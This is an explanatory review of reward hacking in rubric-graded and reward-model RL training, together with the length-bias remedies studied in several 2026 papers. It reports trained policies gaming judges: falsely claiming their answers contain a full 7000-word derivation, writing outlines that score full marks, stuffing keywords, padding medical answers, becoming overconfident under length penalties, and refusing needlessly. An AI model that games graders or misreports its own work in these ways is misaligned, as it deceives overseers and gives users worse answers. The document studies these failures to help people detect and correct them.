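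Counting an expression also requires judging whether each use fits its context. Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which at least one use of it is unnecessary or inappropriate. If 12 of 1,000 answers mention goblins and 3 of those are about folklore, the first rate is 1.2% and the second may be as low as 0.9%. Both rates are useful because many mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data were appropriate, and a filter that matched only animal names would have removed them.

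## Rubric graders and answers that announce their own compliance

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight. Developers use rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A language-model judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

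Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Here is an invented rubric for the question about keeping bread fresh, with marks for three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | With a remark on mould | With a claim as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises freezing bread the user won't eat soon | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
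| Mentions mould | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clearly organised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends the refrigerator | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The first answer to the user's question about stale bread is "Slice the loaf and freeze what you won't eat tomorrow." The second adds "Watch out for mould" and gains a point, although the user didn't ask about mould. The third also says, "This clearly organised answer explains why refrigeration speeds up staling." It gives no such explanation, but a careless judge could accept the sentence as evidence of one and award four more points.

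A rubric judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt. Unlike a reward model fitted to preferences, it lets engineers see which criteria an answer met. Each criterion also adds to the score only once, so extra words help only if they satisfy another criterion, whereas a learned length bonus can keep growing as the answer gets longer. But the judge bases its scores on the answer, including any claims it contains about its own quality.

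Some rubrics require keywords. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce one from RubricHub, a public collection used in several of the experiments below. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each. Keyword stuffing would satisfy both criteria even if the judge made no mistakes.

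### Claims in place of a derivation

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric training. Both used a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to imitate the teacher's complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both students then trained with GRPO on rubric rewards from another model, Qwen3-32B.

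After 600 steps of this training on science questions, a keyword filter flagged 75.2% of answers from the fine-tuned student for claims of compliance or descriptions of their own correctness, structure or length. It flagged 1.7% of the distilled student's answers.

One prompt asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution (the probabilities of a physical system's states) under a minimum-separation constraint. The fine-tuned student wrote that its answer contained the full derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria, and it received full marks. The length claim was almost certainly false, because the judge could process at most 8,192 tokens, too few for 7,000 English words. The distilled student wrote out formulas for the distribution and scored 0.648.

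The researchers told Qwen3-32B to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for bare claims and quoting supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The fine-tuned student's mean score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled student's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two students. Answers that the filter didn't flag kept their original marks, so the stricter grading applied to three quarters of the fine-tuned student's answers and hardly any of the distilled student's. The average loss per flagged answer was about 0.57 for the fine-tuned student and 0.3 for the distilled one.

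In a separate test on held-out science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar strict rules. The distilled student still led, but by much less. It scored 0.735 against the fine-tuned student's 0.682 at 3 billion parameters, and 0.829 against 0.815 at 7 billion. However, this test used a different judge, and GPT-4o-mini is fairly lenient on science answers.

### Why the starting point mattered

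Wang and colleagues suggest that the claims of compliance came from the teacher. They had told it to maximise the rubric score when it wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning, so those answers may have contained such claims alongside real content. A student that imitated them would already make these claims at the start of reinforcement learning, and the judge's mistakes would then reinforce the behaviour. The distilled student, by contrast, never had to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher.

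This explanation fits the covariance formula for early training, in which reinforcement learning amplifies phrases the starting model already produces. Wang and colleagues write only that the difference "may reflect" how the students learned. The teacher was also instructed not to mention the rubric or scoring, so it could have supplied the most explicit claims only by disobeying.

In another run, the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score and asked the teacher only to write a complete answer using the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned student increasingly wrote outlines instead of answers. When it was asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, its response contained instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications but did neither, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

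By step 896, a filter for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the fine-tuned student's answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. Few of the distilled student's answers triggered the filter. The instruction to maximise the score may therefore have affected which exploit developed, but fine-tuning led to an exploit without that instruction. A more direct test of the explanation would be to count the claims in the teacher's answers, then fine-tune a student on answers without them.

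Training may also have trouble removing claims of compliance once they reliably earn full marks. By step 600 of the main run, all eight answers received full rubric credit for 41.2% of prompts. For those prompts, the rubric gave GRPO no signal favoring a real derivation over a claimed one.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

The judge was wrong to credit a derivation that wasn't there. But a poor answer can also score well when the judge marks every criterion correctly, if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

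They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. To find the judge's errors, they had three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

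With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The two judges made similar kinds of errors, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the errors, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work by Yun He and colleagues, whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

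To look for missing criteria, the researchers had the three stronger models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one. With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

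The rubrics' weights offer a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving out unwanted content. It's easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be false or bloated. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

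### Advice buried in long medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medical consultation but attributes more of it to adding up the scores for each criterion. When every criterion earns points separately, an answer can make up for missing the crucial decision by satisfying several easy criteria.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage, the usual measure of success, is the score on detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets of criteria, and its verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

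| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary reward, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Grouped criteria, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Ordinary rubric training made the answers about four times as long and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

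Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. But the judges disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing.

The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

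Their remedy is protocol-level rubrics, which group the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a dimension's combined weight only if it meets all the criteria in that dimension and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the bread example, the advice on freezing and the explanation of refrigeration could form a dimension worth 8 points. The short answer would then earn nothing unless it included the explanation. An answer that falsely claimed to include the explanation could still earn the points if the judge believed it.

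If the criteria are met independently of one another, the expected reward for satisfying one more is the dimension's share of the total weight times the probability that the answer meets all the others in that dimension. For a dimension with 40% of the weight and two other criteria, met with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.04. It rises to 0.4 when the other two are certain to be met, so a model gains more from meeting every criterion in one dimension than from meeting some of the criteria in several.

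Grouping recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that ordinary training lost. Asking the judge for one overall grade on the unchanged checklist worked equally well, with a score of 36.7. The particular groups may therefore matter less than no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Halving the response limit raised appropriateness only to 27.1, so shorter answers alone helped little.

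The results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics omit important criteria. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points without grouping and 17.1 points with it. The added criterion closely resembles the physicians' own, so part of its gain comes from matching the test.

### One sentence with full marks

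Rubric training can also shorten answers drastically. In *ACTG-ARL*, first released in October 2025, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers that matched eight requested attributes, such as the organism and research goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inferred the attributes from each abstract, and the reward was the share of attributes that matched the request.

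The policy began to write one-sentence abstracts. One, which scored 8 out of 8, contained only the statement that the authors tested whether "larval synaptic plasticity is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation" in fruit flies. It named the organism, but the judge had to infer most of the other attributes. For example, the judge inferred neuroscience from the mention of synapses and memory, and the use of replicates from the fact that the study involved animals. The abstract also met the requirement to mention no specific disease.

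This abstract makes no claim about its own compliance, and most of the judge's inferences are defensible. The problem is that no criterion required a proper abstract, which averages about 300 tokens in this dataset. The medical rubrics had around 30 criteria that mostly rewarded additional material, so longer answers could earn more points. Here, one sentence could match all eight attributes, and adding more might only have introduced a mismatch.

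Hu and colleagues fixed this by combining reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples from an earlier version of the model. For each request, they sampled nine abstracts and kept the one that matched the most requested attributes. This model matched requests about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its text stayed much closer to real abstracts.

### Removing criteria at random

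Yang and colleagues try to make shortcuts less reliable by changing which criteria count at each training step. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers during training. Every 20 steps, it also grades answers to questions outside the training data, as does Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much. Claude's grades are used as the gold score.

Yang and colleagues also track the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge rejects. If the training judge credits 80 of 100 criteria and the gold judge rejects 35 of those 80, the overclaim fraction is 35%. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure covers only newly credited criteria, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

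In ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. The same reduced rubric applies to all 16 answers to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

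Removing criteria adds noise to the reward, and it adds the most when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and 1.6 for the second. Training therefore reinforces broad improvements more steadily than a single trick. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

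Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric has two copies of a requirement and the method drops each independently half the time, it removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit.

The table shows average results for the 8-billion-parameter model between steps 400 and 600, in percentages.

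| Criteria removed | Medical gold score | Medical overclaim | Science gold score | Science overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Removing half the criteria reduced the fall in the science gold score from 21.5 points to 16.4 and made little difference to the highest score reached during training. Removing 60% of the criteria left the medical gold score slightly below that of ordinary training.

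The seven-point gain in science is fairly persuasive, but the two-point gain in medicine could be chance. Nearly every result comes from one training run. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter medical model, trained twice with about half the criteria removed. Its gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training. Across the six combinations of subject and model size, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent removal, which is less than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs.

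## What happens when length is penalised

Length still biases reward models' scores, although developers have known about the problem since the first RLHF experiments and researchers have published dozens of remedies. *One Bias After Another*, released in March 2026, tested five public reward models and found a length bias in all of them. Four were recent models close to the state of the art on RewardBench2, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores a good answer above bad ones. The fifth, DeBERTa, was an older model included for comparison.

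### Reward models that mark long answers down

The main test used school maths problems, whose solutions can be made longer without becoming wrong. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a wrong solution, a correct one of about the same length (roughly 180 words) and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, it should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

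The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution. It also gives the rank correlation between score and length across RewardBench2's answers. The "corrected" columns show the results after the researchers tried to remove the bias.

| Reward model | Short correct | Padded correct | Padded, corrected | Correlation | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
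| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when padding made it longer. The four newer models chose the correct solution 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected.

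The positive correlations for the newer models can be consistent with the maths test, because a correlation across many prompts also reflects real differences in quality. Longer answers often contain more, and some prompts lead to answers that are both long and good. The maths test keeps correctness fixed, so it is better evidence of bias.

The same models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in ranking them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model used in both training experiments below, it fell by 27.1 points. On questions they had judged correctly without a suggestion from the user, the five models each favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

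### Removing a direction inside the model

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes the score from it. To find how a model represents verbosity, the researchers averaged the hidden states of padded solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

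corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The method, called mechanistic reward shaping, requires no retraining. If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state h with weights w, the correction changes it by −(p · h)(w · p). Here p · h measures how strongly the answer registers as verbose, and w · p measures how much the model rewards verbosity. The correction therefore lowers the scores of padded answers when the model rewards padding (w · p is positive) and raises them when the model penalises it (w · p is negative).

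This accounts for the last column of the table. The correction nearly eliminated DeBERTa's correlation with length but raised the correlation for the other four, significantly so for AllenAI-Llama-8B. That looks like a failure, yet the same model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. (For Skywork-Llama-8B, the published corrected value of 0.305 lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.)

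The correction also had clearer failures. It barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B with padded solutions. After the correction removed one direction in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a classifier could still rank a padded solution's hidden state above a short one's 77% of the time, so that model evidently stores length in several directions. The correction also did not work for agreement with users. Whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

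### Taking length out of the score

An older remedy changes how the reward model is built. In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two output layers, or heads, on one language model. Engineers train the heads so that the sum of their outputs predicts the labellers' choices. Extra loss terms push one head's output to correlate with length and the other's not to. Engineers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

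Separating length from quality is difficult because answers with more useful content tend to be longer. If the better answers about bread are longer because they explain how to freeze a loaf, a two-head design may assign part of the credit for that explanation to the head that is discarded. Lamparth and colleagues note that when Bu and colleagues tested such a design, overall accuracy fell and errors more than doubled on prompts where labellers preferred the longer answer.

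Post-hoc calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, corrects the scores of a reward model that has already been trained. Engineers use the model to score a large collection of answers, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. The corrected scores have almost no overall relationship with length.

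But a policy's answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one question has answers of 20 and 40 tokens that both score 1, and a harder question has answers of 200 and 220 tokens that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.011 points per token. Subtracting it leaves the longer answer to each question 0.22 points below the shorter one, so the calibration penalises length where there was no bias.

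Both studies, which Lamparth and Fein led, report an experiment with a similar result. Llama-3.2-1B generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. On AlpacaEval's prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model selects from, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores.

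On maths problems, calibration instead left all five models favouring longer answers. This may be because hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores, which would make the fitted curve slope downwards. The selected solutions were correct 61.2% of the time with calibration and 62.1% without it. The researchers used one untuned setting for every reward model, so tuning might improve the results.

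Mechanistic reward shaping did better in this experiment, reducing the average within-prompt correlation to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on maths. Accuracy on maths rose to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices got worse, winning 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons against its uncorrected choices.

### Rescaling the reward within a group

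Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, leave the reward model alone and change the reward during GRPO training. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), compares each answer's length with the average for its group:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

With α = 1/3, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The average is over the policy's current answers to the same prompt, so an answer of a given length loses less reward on a question that needs a long answer than on one that needs a sentence.

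Most length penalties are instead subtracted from the reward. Li and colleagues object that this rewards brevity whether or not the answer is good. If four answers to a prompt all score 0, a subtracted penalty gives the shortest one the highest reward, and GRPO reinforces it. Under GR3, all four remain at 0. The length term matters more as the reward R rises, so the policy gains from being brief only if its answer also earns a reward. When the researchers compared the two forms, every strength of subtracted penalty they tried shortened answers rapidly and lowered the task reward.

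The paper presents the multiplicative form as suitable for arbitrary reward scales, but it works only if rewards are never negative. With α = 1/3, a reward of −2 becomes −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so the longer answer scores higher. The chat experiments avoided this problem by using PAR's sigmoid reward, which is always positive.

In these experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode switched off, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The table gives scores and mean answer lengths on two benchmarks judged by a language model. Only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

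| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

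On Arena-Hard, plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR3 kept the answers at 1,178 tokens and raised the score to 92.8. Most of GR3's gain therefore came from reinforcement learning rather than length control. The result still supports GR3, because it did at least as well as plain GRPO with about half the tokens, even though an uncorrected judge may well favour longer answers.

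The clearest sign that plain GRPO was exploiting length comes from the smaller model, whose Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points while its length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell below the starting model's. With GR3, both scores improved.

The penalty in these runs was small. Li and colleagues chose α in a short trial phase, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never fell below its group's mean reward. For chat, α was 0.00133, so doubling an average answer's length lowered its reward by about 0.13%. Early in training, an extra point from the reward model raises the reward by much more than that. Once the policy's answer scores seven points above the reference answer, another point adds only 0.0006, less than half of what doubling the length takes away. This may explain why answers under GR3 grew at first and then shrank.

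### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues examined what else changes when a penalty shortens the answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, again with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a fixed price for length:

reward = R − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, with different random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering options. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also gave the probability that its answer was right.

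| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left MMLU unchanged. But at λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The policies trained without a penalty performed about as well as the starting model on all these measures, so the penalty caused the change. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%, but its upper end is still below the unpenalised result. At λ = 4, the changes were too small to distinguish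 reliably from chance.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where a remedy suppresses one surface feature and optimisation shifts to another that the reward model also scores highly. A length penalty could plausibly make answers sound more confident, because expressing doubt takes words. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points, and the reward model already scores hedged answers lower.

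The results are stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation. The policy's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or count how often the policies declined to answer. They suggest checking whether the reward model scores confident answers higher when responses to the same prompt are equally long.

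Policies could also exploit other features when length is penalised. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Miao, Zhang and colleagues in which policies trained with a similar penalty subtracted from the reward still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused requests needlessly.

A length penalty might also favour agreement with users. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often policies abandoned an answer when the user questioned it.

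### Why a fixed test set can't show where the bias went

Researchers often check a remedy by scoring a fixed set of answers and confirming that the scores no longer depend on length. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence, and a remedy deletes the length term. If the two features are unrelated in the test set, the corrected scores no longer correlate with length and the weight on confidence stays the same, so the remedy appears to have worked.

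The effect of training depends on the answers the policy itself writes. Under the covariance formula from the sycophancy study, each feature shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. For example, two starting models might both be trained with β = 1. Length and confidence are unrelated in the first model's answers but have a correlation of −0.5 in the second's, because its shorter answers hedge less.

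| Shift during training | Features unrelated | Shorter answers more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Length, original reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Length, corrected reward | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Confidence, original reward | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Confidence, corrected reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the second model, the preference for length had been limiting the rise in confidence, so removing it doubles that rise from 0.5 to 1.0. In the first model, confidence rises by the same amount as before. The test set and all the scores on it are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can show whether the bias has disappeared or moved.

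Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by adding a third feature, true quality. They construct four starting models that get the same result on every measurement on the fixed data, even measurements that use the true reward. The same remedy improves quality for two of the models and reduces it for the other two. Within each pair, it shifts another bias in only one of the models.

The proof holds only if the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, researchers could estimate what the trained policy would do by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β), though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. A fixed test can still help to predict the quality of the trained policy, but can't guarantee it. In an earlier experiment with ten reward models, accuracy on a fixed benchmark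 had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the policies that PPO produced.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using best-of-n selection or a short training run to optimise against the reward model before and after applying the remedy, then comparing the resulting answers. They advise measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and using at least two different starting models.

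### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none meets this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment rather than the original papers. Twelve others measured the optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't report whether a stated set of other biases had grown. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the remedy changed the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

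The survey shows that few people have checked whether the remedies relocate the bias, so it doesn't establish that most of them do. The researchers also set a demanding standard themselves, and their own mechanistic reward shaping is among the five works in which quality fell in at least one case.

### Does GR3 avoid the problem?

GR3 partly meets this test, since Li and colleagues measured the trained policy's quality. But the two training experiments have almost no measurements in common.

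| | Li and colleagues | Lamparth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the penalty | Multiplies the reward | Subtracts from the reward |
| Length compared with the starting model | 1% longer (8B), 21% longer (4B) | 2% shorter (λ = 4), 11% shorter (λ = 8) |
| Quality of chat answers, by a model judge | Rose | Not measured |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Not measured | Unchanged |
| Factual questions without options | Not measured | Accuracy fell at λ = 8 |
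| Stated confidence | Not measured | Rose at λ = 8 |
| Giving way when the user objects | Not measured | No clear change |

A GR3 policy could have become more confident and less accurate on trivia without changing the published chat scores. A judge that gives confident answers higher scores might even have rewarded the change. Li and colleagues also report results on mathematics and code, but these come from separate training runs in which a program checked the answers, so they don't measure side effects in the chat models.

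There are still two reasons to expect less harm from GR3. First, its multiplicative form gives a policy little to gain from shortening a bad answer. Second, GR3 kept answers close to the starting model's length. Lamparth and colleagues' unpenalised policies had lengthened their answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training cut every answer off at 256, so there was little padding to remove. At λ = 8, the penalty pushed answers well below the starting model's length, and accuracy clearly fell. At λ = 4, answers stayed close to that length, and the evidence of harm is weak.

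The mathematics results show that large cuts in length needn't be harmful. On the 2024 AIME competition, GR3 reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 60.1%. But a learned reward model may favour answers that sound sure, unlike a program that checks only the final answer. A direct comparison would train the same policy separately with each kind of penalty, adjust the penalties so that the answers are equally long, and test both versions on TriviaQA.

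## Why these exploits tend towards low entropy, and when they do not

Whether a reward-hacking policy has low entropy, meaning that its output is nearly deterministic, depends on whether we measure the entropy of a single word, of a whole response or of the responses to many prompts. These policies are commonly said to have low entropy because many surface exploits are repetitive. For example, a policy that opens nearly every answer with "Unfortunately" seems to have lost its variety.

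Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, 0.69 nats when two outcomes are equally likely and 1.39 nats when four are.

### Tokens, responses and prompts

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. The "policy entropy" in training logs is usually the average token entropy over every position in a sample of responses, which is how *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines it.

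Response entropy measures how widely a policy's probability is spread over all complete responses to one prompt. It is the sum of the token entropies along a response, averaged over the responses the policy might write, so it tends to grow with length. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines both token entropy and response entropy. If a policy writes 50-token answers with an average token entropy of 0.5 nats, its response entropy is 25 nats. If it learns to pad them to 200 tokens at 0.3 nats each, token entropy falls but response entropy rises to 60 nats. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this property to shorten solutions by subtracting the summed token entropy from the reward.

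TikTok's query rewriter showed a small difference of this kind. Without the length penalty, its entropy over the ten most likely next tokens was lower, but its rewrites were longer. Multiplying this per-token entropy by the average rewrite length gives roughly 12.2 nats per rewrite without the penalty and 11.6 with it.

Cross-prompt entropy measures the variety of responses when the prompt is also random. A policy that always gives the same correct answer to a question has a response entropy of 0. But if it answers 1,000 equally common questions with 1,000 different answers, its cross-prompt entropy is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A template lowers cross-prompt entropy because the response no longer depends much on the question.

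The table shows what these definitions imply for several exploits.

| Exploit | Token entropy | Response entropy | Cross-prompt entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same opening on every prompt | Falls in the opening words | Falls slightly | Falls sharply for the opening |
| Passage copied within a response | Falls during the copies | Barely changes | Barely changes if the passage fits the prompt |
| Padding with new material | May not change | Rises | Usually rises |
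| Same very short reply to everything | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Favoured word in a few answers | Barely changes | Barely changes | Barely changes |

### Reward alone favours a single response

Suppose a policy can give only four responses to a prompt. Three are ordinary answers, each with a probability of 0.33 and a reward of 1. The fourth is a template with a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 3.

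The average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3, or 1.02. Each additional percentage point of probability moved to the template adds another 0.02, because the average reward is linear in the probabilities. The average is therefore highest when the policy gives the template every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so collapse alone isn't evidence of a flawed reward. In the example, the arithmetic would be the same if the fourth response were the best answer.

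The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it implies low response entropy for a given prompt, but the best answer about bread can still differ from the best answer about tax. Cross-prompt entropy falls only if the same text or feature scores well on many prompts.

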